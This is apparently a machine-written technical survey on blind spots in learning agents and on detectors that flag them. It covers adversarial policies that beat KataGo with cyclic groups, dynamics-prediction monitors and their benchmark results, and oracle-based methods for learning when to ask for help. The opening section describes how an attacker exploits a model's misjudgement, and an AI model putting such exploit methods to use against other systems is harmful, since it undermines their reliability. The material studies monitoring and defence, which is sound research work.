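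Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, yet it lost to human amateurs. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it places a small group of stones for KataGo to surround and then encircles the surrounding stones. KataGo's stones form a loop, known as a cyclic group, and KataGo fails to rescue them in time.

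For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before its group was captured. In one game analysed by a Go expert on the team, KataGo could have saved its group with an easy move as late as move 189. In some games, the estimate fluctuated sharply near the end, so an alarm triggered by sudden changes might have gone off, but possibly too late to save the group.

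Other Go programs share the weakness. In a discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, reports that he manually tested three independently trained programs on cyclic positions and that all three misjudged them badly, as KataGo did. An ensemble of such programs might therefore have agreed on the wrong answer despite their separate encoders.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

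In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08 per cent of games started from cyclic positions. The original attack gradually stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their program further against the improved KataGo, and their program then won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. They trained a new attacker against each, and all three attackers won with cyclic groups:

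| Defence | Games won by the new attacker, at 65,536 visits per move |
|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in KataGo's training (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks, and worked well against attacks the programs had already encountered. To a human, the new attacks differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues infer that the networks did not generalise smoothly from one kind of loop to others.

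They also found an attack without loops, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits against a KataGo version from December 2023. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so KataGo had the relevant information but did not use it properly.

### What happens inside KataGo

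Wu's theory is that the blind spot comes from counting the same liberties more than once. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network could count a large group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a loop the totals can travel round and include the same liberties again. If a loop has four liberties and the totals go round three times, the count would be 12, and a group in serious danger would appear safe.

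A correct count would require the network to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu estimated that large loops occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so training would offer little reward for learning to do this. In support, he noted that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the loop, even if the inner stones remained surrounded. He was over 70 per cent confident in the general explanation but had not directly confirmed the counting mechanism.

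The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the part of this theory that attributes the failure to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. Loops are rare in training, which could explain why both kinds of network fail.

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's internal activations. They compared positions containing a loop with nearly identical ones where they had moved or recoloured one or two stones to break the loop. This had almost no effect on the true state of the game, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26 of the network, two or three of the 256 channels responded differently across the whole board. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels.

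Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may not be the root cause of the error, because the trained and untrained networks already differed substantially in earlier layers. They also didn't alter the channels to test whether KataGo's judgement improved, so the study links the channels to the error without showing that they cause it.

KataGo's losses involving cyclic shapes don't show ordinary aliasing either. Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)", but they infer this from the programs' repeated losses, and KataGo's layer 26 does respond to whether a loop is complete. The network may instead fail to distinguish a safe loop from one that is about to be captured. If Wu is right, it assigns both a high liberty count and treats them alike. Researchers could test this by comparing KataGo's features for pairs of loops that differ only in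 whether they can escape.

Large loops are so rare that a novelty score might flag them even while KataGo's win estimate remains high. But a loop consists of familiar local patterns of stones. Its only unusual feature is that the ends of the chain meet, and a detector could give that too little weight.

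## Detectors that watch how the world responds

Each of the warning signals that Trinh and colleagues tested in CoinRun scored a single moment of the game, but some differences only appear over time. An ambulance and a big white car can look identical in one camera frame, until the ambulance closes in quickly and pulls out to overtake while the car keeps its distance. A network that has learned how ordinary traffic moves would predict the car's behaviour in both cases and be wrong about the ambulance.

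In symbols, two states s and s′ produce the same observation, but the next observation after action a has a different distribution:

P(o_next | s, a) ≠ P(o_next | s′, a).

If the detector's input includes this difference, the prediction error can separate the two states even though the agent's features merge them.

### Predict, act, compare

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built the detector that later work uses as its standard comparison, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). A dynamics model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action. The method has six steps:

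1. Run the trained agent in its training environment and record every state, action and next state. Haider and colleagues recorded 50 episodes and kept a tenth of them for validation.
2. Train five networks on resamples of the other records. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state.
3. Compute the anomaly score on the validation records and choose a threshold from the results, such as the highest score.
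4. During use, take the current state and the agent's chosen action, and draw 200 predictions of the next state from each network.
5. Let the agent act and observe the actual next state.
6. Compute the score, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

The score is

h = min over b and k of (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ^(b,k) − sᵢ)²,

where s is the actual next state, n is how many numbers it contains, and ŝ^(b,k) is the kth prediction from network b. Taking the minimum means that a transition counts as normal if even one of the 1,000 predictions was close. This worked better than taking the mean, median or maximum.

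Suppose the state is just the distance to the vehicle behind. For white cars, the change in this distance over the next second has a mean of 0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Among 1,000 predictions, the most extreme would typically put the vehicle about 1.6 metres closer. If an ambulance gets 4 metres closer, the score is about (4 − 1.6)², or 5.8, compared with almost zero for a white car that gets 0.5 metres closer.

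This works only if ambulances are missing from the training data. If 5 per cent of the recorded vehicles were ambulances, a network that predicts a single bell curve would widen it to a standard deviation of about 1 metre. The most extreme prediction would then be about 3.5 metres, and the ambulance's score would fall to about 0.3. The validation records would also contain ambulances, which would raise the threshold.

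Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks by changing body masses, altering the agent's actions or applying outside forces. Its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe changes. It was close to 0.5 for changes of about 1 per cent, but those changes barely affected the agent's reward.

Haider and colleagues also tried using the spread of the 1,000 predictions as the score, without comparing them with the outcome. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, this had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.96 for prediction error. They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes. On CartPole, there may also be a simpler reason. The agent compensated so well for the disturbances that its reward fell by only 2 per cent, so the cart probably stayed in familiar states. The spread depends only on the current state and action, which still looked normal,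 while prediction error also takes into account the outcome, where the disturbance appeared.

### When the alarm comes too late

A prediction error, like any signal based on outcomes, is available only after the agent has acted. That may be soon enough if the driving agent can still pull over a second later, but it doesn't protect against a first action that the agent can't undo.

The agent's sensors may also never register the consequence. If the ambulance gets stuck behind the agent and keeps the same distance a white car would, the agent's observations match the predictions even though a patient arrives late at the hospital. A detector that predicts the agent's features instead of its observations could miss even more, because the encoder might discard the overtaking manoeuvre too. This could affect agents that plan with a learned world model. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection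 in World Models* (2023) proposes scoring novelty for such agents by the mismatch between the states their model predicts and the states they observe.

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured how often alarms come in time. They trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 trials. They then changed the task in five ways, for example by making the box larger or 20 times heavier, or by setting it in motion. The dangerous event was dropping the box. For each drop, they replayed the episode, stopping the arm earlier each time, to find the last moment at which stopping would have prevented the drop.

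PEDM separated the changed tasks from the original with a mean AUROC of 0.90. But when the threshold was fixed and only alarms that came in time were counted, its true-positive rate was 65 per cent and its false-positive rate was 81 per cent. The false-positive rate was high partly because the changed tasks were often harmless.

The heavy box is close to a real blind spot, because the arm's 25 inputs describe positions and movements but not weight. Until the gripper touches the box, nothing in the input distinguishes it from a normal one. The arm had dangerous drops in 30 of 100 trials, and stopping in time could have prevented all of them. PEDM had a true-positive rate of 43 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a detector that measured how far each state was from the nearest training state. Using transitions helped, but for most of the drops PEDM still raised the alarm too late or not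 at all. It also had a higher false-positive rate, 56 per cent compared with 40 per cent.

### Other detectors, 2021 to 2025

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced an early benchmark of seven simulated control tasks, each with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the physics, such as wind or different gravity. The paper's detector used a recurrent network to predict observations Δ steps ahead. A larger Δ helped with sensors that drifted slowly but delayed the alarm by at least Δ steps. On Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, recurrent memory raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89. Changes to the physics were harder to detect than sensor faults in every task. The detectors raised false alarms on roughly 10 per cent of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use.

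Real faults often persist. Dust on a lens, for example, distorts every frame in the same way. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduces DEXTER, a detector designed for such cases. It computes hundreds of statistics over the last ten observations and uses sets of random decision trees to score how unusual they are. In one test, the noise in the observations stayed the same size, but each noise value began to depend on the one before. DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 and PEDM 0.51, presumably because each step still looked ordinary by itself. PEDM usually did better on severe disturbances. With strong noise in CartPole's actions, for example, it had an AUROC of 0.98 and DEXTER 0.55.

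Nasvytis and colleagues also accumulate evidence over time. If A_t is the score at step t and Ā is its average on normal data, they compute

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + A_t − Ā)

and raise an alarm when S_t passes a threshold. If an ambulance that follows slightly too closely raises the score by 0.2 at every step, a threshold of 4 produces an alarm after about 20 steps, even if no single score looks suspicious.

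In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) train autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and use the reconstruction error as the detection score. They point out that uncertainty about value can miss an improbable transition, such as an ambulance suddenly overtaking the driving agent, when the value estimate is confident. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, their detector had an AUROC of 0.762 for altered physics and actions, compared with 0.648 for PEDM.

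Prashant and colleagues also describe their detection rate as guaranteed, because they set the threshold with conformal prediction, a method that ranks scores from a calibration set. But that set contains only familiar transitions, so the ranking alone controls only how often they trigger an alarm. Guaranteeing that the detector catches anomalies also requires anomalies to have larger errors than familiar transitions, and an ambulance that moves like a white car does not.

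*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average over a short window and the similarity between the latest value and the earlier ones. The detector needed about 600 times less computation and was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives. If two simple statistics are enough, the anomalies in these benchmarks probably leave obvious traces in the observations.

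### OOD-RL-Bench

In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues used OOD-RL-Bench to compare eight detectors on LunarLander. The agent receives eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rotation speed and whether each leg touches the ground) and controls three engines. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine anomalies. Each anomaly began at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

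Each score from an anomalous flight was compared with the score at the same step of a normal flight, because some scores rise during any flight. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812 even when nothing was wrong.

| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
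| Time-series features | Statistics over a recent window | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | How rare such states were in training | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of next-state predictions | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Scaled distance from the training average | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How quickly similar trajectories diverge | 0.539 | 261.6 |
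| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The best detector depended on the anomaly:

| Anomaly | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State noise | Random noise in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Correlation break | Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Feature dropout | Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
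| Regime switch | All readings shifted and more variable | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Dynamics scaling | Every change of state enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Stuck actuator | An engine command repeats | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Gradual drift | Changes of state slowly enlarged | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Observation delay | Readings several steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Changes enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

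Prediction error did better than disagreement, as in Haider and colleagues' 2023 experiments. PEDM had the highest mean AUROC but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Part of the reason is that Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in the validation data, while they used a high percentile for most other detectors. PEDM's delay for action-conditioned dynamics was 334 steps, the value assigned to a flight without an alarm, so it never raised one there. With dynamics scaling, time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899) but raised the alarm after 27 steps on average.

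Detection also depends on how much the dynamics change. For dynamics scaling, PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when each change of state was 2.2 times as large as normal, but 0.608 when it was 1.15 times as large.

The low score for action-conditioned dynamics may partly reflect how the benchmark labels steps. The physics changes only when the main engine fires, but every step after the onset counts as anomalous. If the engine fired on 30 per cent of steps and the other steps looked normal, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. This limit is rough because the altered steps also change the rest of the flight.

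Observation delay is closer to aliasing. Each delayed reading is an ordinary state, so a density score cannot detect the delay. The readings are inconsistent only with the agent's recorded actions, which PEDM takes into account.

All these results come from one agent in one game, without images or hidden variables.

### What high scores leave untested

Mittag and colleagues created five of the nine anomalies by altering the recorded observations, which are the detectors' input. The other four affect the engines or the physics, and soon change the lander's position and velocity, which are also in the input. An AUROC of 0.999 therefore shows that a detector can recognise a faulty sensor, but not that it can distinguish two states with the same observations. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' version of Catcher, the input doesn't show whether a fruit is bad. If bad fruit falls like good fruit,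 PEDM would predict both equally well, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

Changes to the physics resemble aliasing at first, because the state looks the same and only the response differs. Results on dynamics scaling and the heavy box are therefore relevant to blind spots that soon change what the agent observes. However, none of these benchmarks tests whether the agent's features merge the two situations. They also label steps by whether something has changed, not by whether the agent's action is wrong, and a stronger wind, for example, may not require a different action. Haider and colleagues' 2023 experiments also left out changes that don't affect reward, although such changes can still matter for safety.

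### A test for aliased states

A direct test would use matched pairs of states that differ in one hidden fact:

1. Choose a fact that changes which action is right, such as the weight of a box or whether a white vehicle is an ambulance.
2. Save a state in the simulator and make a copy in which only that fact is different.
3. Have an oracle judge the agent's chosen action in both states, and keep the pair if the action is acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other.
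4. Keep only pairs whose features are as close as those of two ordinary safe states. Train a probe on some pairs and test it on others to check that the features don't reveal the hidden fact.
5. Run the agent from both states with the same random numbers, and record each detector's score before the first action and after every step.

The result at each step is the share of pairs in which the dangerous state has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error at 0.5 is 0.025, so a result of 0.55 would be two standard errors above chance.

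The pairs should be grouped by where the difference can be found, because the expected result differs between groups. In the table, the two members of each pair are assumed to have identical features before the agent acts.

| Where the pair differs | Score from the agent's features, before acting | Score from camera images, before acting | Error in predicting observations, after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
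| In the image, but not in the features | 0.5 | Above 0.5 if the score gives the detail enough weight | Possibly above 0.5 |
| Only in what happens next | 0.5 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 if the change is large enough |
| In nothing the sensors record | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A result well above 0.5 where the table requires 0.5 would point to a mistake in the test, such as dangerous states that come later in the episode than the safe ones. The test should also include pairs with a harmless difference, such as a red car and a blue one, to catch detectors that raise an alarm at any change.

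The robot arm from Haider and colleagues' 2024 study would be a good place to start. Each pair of runs would have the same starting positions, with a normal box in one run and a heavy box in the other. Every detector should give both runs the same score until the gripper touches the box. From then on, researchers could measure whether the scores separate while stopping the arm would still prevent a drop.

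## Ways to bring back the missing distinction

A remedy has to supply the missing information at or before the step where it was lost. If the camera records an ambulance's markings but the encoder drops them, a better encoder may be enough. If the camera never records them, the information has to come from another sensor or from a person who can see the vehicle. Making better use of what the agent already receives takes fewer resources than bringing in information from outside.

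### Encoders that preserve distance

One way to prevent feature collapse is to use a distance-preserving encoder h, which must satisfy, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖,

with L₁ greater than 0. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features, which would make the network generalise badly.

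*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gets both bounds from a residual network, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most α times as much as the inputs do, with α below 1, they can't cancel the difference between the inputs. Over n blocks, L₁ is (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ is (1 + α)ⁿ. The paper keeps α small with spectral normalization, which estimates at every training step the most that each weight matrix can stretch an input, and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a cap.

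The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, L₁ is about 0.001, so an ambulance and a white car that start 1 unit apart could end up about 0.001 apart. In practice, the guarantee may not hold at all. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a cap of 3, the lowest that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, but the proof requires α below 1. They also acknowledge that the layers that shrink the image don't satisfy the condition. The evidence for these encoders is therefore mainly experimental.

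Three methods combine spectral normalization with different measures of uncertainty:

- **SNGP**, from Liu and colleagues, replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process based on random features.
- **DUE**, from van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process that summarises the training data with a few representative points.
- **DDU**, from Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps an ordinary classifier and, after training, fits one normal distribution per class to the features. A low density then serves as the warning.

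SNGP and DUE differ when data are plentiful. Van Amersfoort and colleagues fitted both to a curve with a gap in the training data. With 1,000 points, SNGP's uncertainty was high in the gap, but with a million points it was as low there as near the data. DUE's uncertainty stayed high in the gap in both cases. Reinforcement-learning agents often train on millions of frames, so this could be a problem when they use SNGP.

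Mukhoti and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, then measured how well each method detected house numbers and the more similar photographs in CIFAR-100. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary classifier's output | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 |

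DDU roughly matched the ensemble with a single network. Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the distance constraint more cleanly than the earlier comparison, which used two different architectures. They trained a language model to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 services, then tested whether it could detect requests that fit none of them. The ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.897. A Gaussian-process output layer raised this to 0.941, and adding spectral normalization, which imposes the distance constraint, to the same network raised it to 0.969. The constraint helped, but the output layer accounted for more than half of the gain.

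### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Postels and colleagues argue that these tests should instead measure how well an uncertainty estimate separates a model's wrong predictions from its right ones. A method can detect house numbers well without doing that. They tested several methods on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. They also trained networks to label every pixel in midday street scenes from a driving simulator, then tested them on scenes with a lower sun and rain. Here the AUROC is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a right one.

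| Method | Damaged photographs | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary classifier's output | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 |

On the street scenes, DDU did slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues explain that it relies only on where the features lie and ignores the prediction. Dusk can make a road look unfamiliar even where the network still labels it correctly. A blind spot is defined by a wrong action, so this test is closer to what a driving agent needs than the test with house numbers. It is still indirect, because the errors came from degraded images and not from the network treating two clear images as the same.

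Postels and colleagues also found that a stronger distance constraint did not reliably give better uncertainty. They suspect this is because spectral normalization preserves the Euclidean distance between images, which may have little to do with their content. Liu and colleagues had argued that the constraint's upper bound makes the features insensitive to meaningless pixel changes, and that the encoder therefore preserves meaningful distances.

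A simple calculation supports Postels and colleagues. Suppose a lit lamp changes 7 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame by 0.5 each. The frames with and without the lamp lit are then 0.5 × √7, or about 1.3, apart. If the daylight changes slightly and every pixel shifts by 0.05, the distance is 0.05 × 84, or 4.2. An encoder that preserved these distances perfectly would restore the lamp to the features but under-weight it, because the slight change in daylight would move the features about three times as far.

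### Reconstruction and separate encoders

Another way to keep information is to train the encoder on a second task. In MIR, a method from Postels's earlier work, a decoder reconstructs the input from the features during training, so discarding detail increases the training loss. When Postels and colleagues tested networks on rotated digits, giving reconstruction more weight correlated with better error detection (a rank correlation of 0.96). But on the street scenes, MIR had an AUROC of 0.744, well below the ordinary classifier's 0.854.

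Small details count for little in a reconstruction objective, just as they do in a reconstruction-error score. If the simulator contains no ambulances, an encoder that can't represent a flashing lamp is not penalized, because it never has to reconstruct one. Predicting the next observation is a better objective in one respect, because it can make a small detail matter if that detail helps predict a large movement, such as a vehicle pulling out to overtake. The training data would still have to include vehicles that have flashing lamps and behave this way.

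Engineers can also leave the agent unchanged and give the detector its own encoder, trained on a broader task than earning reward in the simulator. This avoids the agent's aliasing, but the score can still give an important detail too little weight, as Deep SVDD's did with the coin in CoinRun. A separate detector can also only stop the agent or call for help, not teach the agent to act differently beside an ambulance.

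### The cost of noticing everything

A detector that responds to every change will also respond to changes that don't matter. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a simulated highway task, where the trees were green in the agent's simulator but red on the test road. A model that used all the available inputs to learn when a human should take over treated red trees as a sign of danger. Because red trees were everywhere, the human drove all the time, making the agent useless.

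Even a much better detector can raise too many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose it flags every ambulance, but also 5 per cent of other big white vehicles. If one big white vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, the detector raises about 25 false alarms for every real one.

Engineers could train the detector to ignore trees and daylight, but first they would have to know that trees don't matter and flashing lamps do. They can't learn this from the simulator, where neither affects reward, so they have to learn it from the new setting.

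### Several hypotheses about the goal

Some methods train the members of an ensemble to learn different rules that all fit the training data but give different answers on unlabelled observations from the new setting.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents DivDis, a supervised learning method that trains one network with several output heads. Every head must fit the labelled data. On unlabelled data from the new setting, training penalises the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. For two heads that each answer "yes" half the time, it is 1 bit if they always agree and 0 if their answers are unrelated. A few labels from the new setting then determine which head to use.

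Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to the agent that runs past the coin. Their algorithm is called ACE, for "algorithm for concept extrapolation", and the experiment had five steps:

1. Train the agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and record which situations brought a reward. Each record contains the last two frames and the agent's action.
2. Explore 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, and save the images from the first 50 steps of each, without any information about reward.
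3. Use ACE to find two possible reward functions that fit the training levels but differ on the new images. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other to reward getting the coin.
4. Either average the two functions, which gives a "prudent" agent, or have a person choose between two images that show what each function rewards.
5. Train the agent further on the new levels with the resulting function as its reward. With the function a person chose, this took 100,000 steps.

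Armstrong and colleagues then tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Their baseline was a program that always moves right and sometimes jumps.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.6 percentage points better than the program that always moves right. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this gain to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and obstacles. With one human choice, the gain was 16.2 points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

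Some of the gain may come from the extra practice on the new levels, which the standard agent didn't get. No agent was trained on the true reward in those levels, so it is also hard to judge how close 71.70 per cent is to the best possible result. The paper doesn't explain how ACE, which is proprietary, finds the two functions in step 3.

Scores based on the agent's features had failed, but ACE succeeded, partly because it worked from images that showed the coin. It also needed images of coins in new places. For the driving agent, the equivalent would be footage from real roads, in which only about two of every 1,000 big white vehicles would be ambulances.

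The driving agent's problem is also harder because its training data doesn't hint at the right hypothesis. In CoinRun, the agent touched a coin every time it earned a reward, so "get the coin" was an obvious alternative to "go right". In the simulator without ambulances, "pull over for ambulances" and "pull over for ice-cream vans" both fit the data perfectly. A method that keeps only two hypotheses might never produce the right one, and then a person couldn't choose it.

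### Learning blind spots from an oracle

An oracle's labels can supply the missing judgement directly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a five-step method to turn these labels into a model that predicts where the agent needs help.

The agent can collect labels from an oracle's corrections or demonstrations. With corrections, the agent acts while the oracle watches. If the agent is about to do something unacceptable, the oracle stops it and gives it a better action. With demonstrations, the oracle does the task itself, and the agent compares each of the oracle's actions with what it would have done. The agent's action is labeled acceptable if the two match and unacceptable if they differ, though an "unacceptable" label may be wrong because two different actions can both be acceptable.

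**Labels can be grouped by observation.** The agent can't tell which of several merged states a label came from, so beside big white vehicles it might collect a list such as "acceptable, acceptable, unacceptable, acceptable".

The Dawid–Skene algorithm resolves conflicting labels by expectation maximization. It estimates the share of observations that are blind spots, and how often blind spots and safe observations receive each kind of label. It starts from the average label for each observation, calculates those rates, uses them to recompute the probability that each observation is a blind spot, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. When labels come from corrections, a safe observation can never receive an unacceptable label, so the algorithm fixes that rate at zero.

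Ramakrishnan and colleagues **train a classifier** to predict blind spots from the agent's observations, including observations the oracle never labelled. The classifier is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Blind spots are rare, so they repeat the blind-spot examples in the training set until the two classes are balanced. This makes the classifier predict too many blind spots, so they set aside 30 per cent of the data and use it to choose a threshold at which the classifier flags the same share of observations as the Dawid–Skene estimate.

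**Ask for help.** When the classifier's probability passes the threshold, the agent asks the oracle for an action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The third step can go wrong when a danger is rare. Suppose a share α of all observations are blind spots, and a blind spot receives an acceptable label with probability q. After n acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones, the probability that an observation is a blind spot is

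αqⁿ / (αqⁿ + 1 − α).

Let α be 0.2. If the typical blind spot is dangerous half the time, q is 0.5, and ten acceptable labels reduce the probability of a blind spot from 20 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. But if only one big white vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, q for that observation is 0.998, and ten acceptable labels should reduce the probability only to 19.7 per cent. The algorithm estimates a single q for all blind spots, so if most of them are dangerous half the time, it will wrongly conclude that big white vehicles are almost certainly safe.

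### Results in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in Catcher and in an altered version of Flappy Bird, a game where a bird has to fly between pipes. In this version, some pipes are copper and others steel, but the agent can't observe the material. Low copper pipes cause dangerous winds, so the bird should approach them close to the ground, but the agent has learned to fly high. In both games, the oracle was a program with access to the true state.

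They measured the classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged observations that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that it flags. A perfect score is 1. For comparison, they replaced the Dawid–Skene step with a majority vote, or skipped it and trained the classifier on every label. When the labels came from randomly chosen states in Catcher, Dawid–Skene did much better than both alternatives. The majority vote marked most observations as safe because acceptable labels were far more common. When the labels came from demonstrations and the oracle rejected only serious mistakes, Dawid–Skene did no better than a majority vote.

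The kind of feedback mattered a great deal. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report these results for the lenient oracle:

| Feedback | Catcher: F1 on unlabelled observations | Flappy Bird: reward | Flappy Bird: steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with the oracle reviewing each mismatch | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
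| None, agent never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, agent always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed about 58 per cent of the reward gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only 14 per cent of steps. This is useful, but the agent still made many serious mistakes.

Reviewing the mismatches made the labels more accurate, but the agent then did worse than one that never asked for help, because a good demonstrator stays away from danger. In Catcher, the demonstrator moves away from bad fruit while it is still far off. Under the review, the agent's different action counted as acceptable at that distance, so the agent moved towards the fruit without asking for help. It then reached states that no demonstration had covered. Without the review, the agent treated every mismatch as dangerous and asked early enough to stay away.

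Classifiers trained on labels from randomly chosen states did much better in Catcher, with F1 scores of 0.700 and 0.833 on unlabelled observations. But nobody could put a real car into randomly chosen dangerous situations to collect such labels.

Corrections miss the most dangerous states, because the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches them. To cover these states, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated how observations follow one another in the game and extended each "unacceptable" label to the observations likely to come next. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent run into danger uncorrected.

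A more accurate classifier didn't always make the agent safer. In another experiment in Catcher, the oracle gave 50,000 labels through demonstrations. When it chose at random among acceptable actions instead of always taking the best one, its labels became more varied and the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.96. But the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were, so it set the threshold too high, and the agent asked for help on 15 per cent of steps instead of 29 per cent. Its reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. Ramakrishnan and colleagues got better results when they used a third of the labels, those from the best demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots were, and the rest to locate them.

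### Testing the key assumption

The classifier can generalise only if blind spots correlate with something in the agent's observations. Both games meet this condition by design. In Catcher, bad fruit falls only on the right side of the screen, and the agent's input includes the fruit's position. In Flappy Bird, the danger comes from copper pipes near the ground, and the input includes the height of the pipes. Neither game tests how the method performs when the observations contain no such correlate.

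Even a weak clue is useful. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a noisy feature that detects 30 per cent of ambulances. The agent could learn to hand over control in those cases, but the other 70 per cent would remain a problem.

Under complete aliasing, the method can still learn that big white vehicles are risky, but it has to flag all of them or none. If it flags them, the oracle looks at each vehicle and supplies the missing fact.

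Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a request. In the earlier example, driving on is worth 10 beside a white car and −40 beside an ambulance, and pulling over is worth 6. With one ambulance in 500 big white vehicles, the three possible responses have these average values:

- If the agent always drives on, the average is 9.9.
- If it always pulls over, the average is 6.
- If it always asks the oracle, the average is 9.992, minus the cost of asking.

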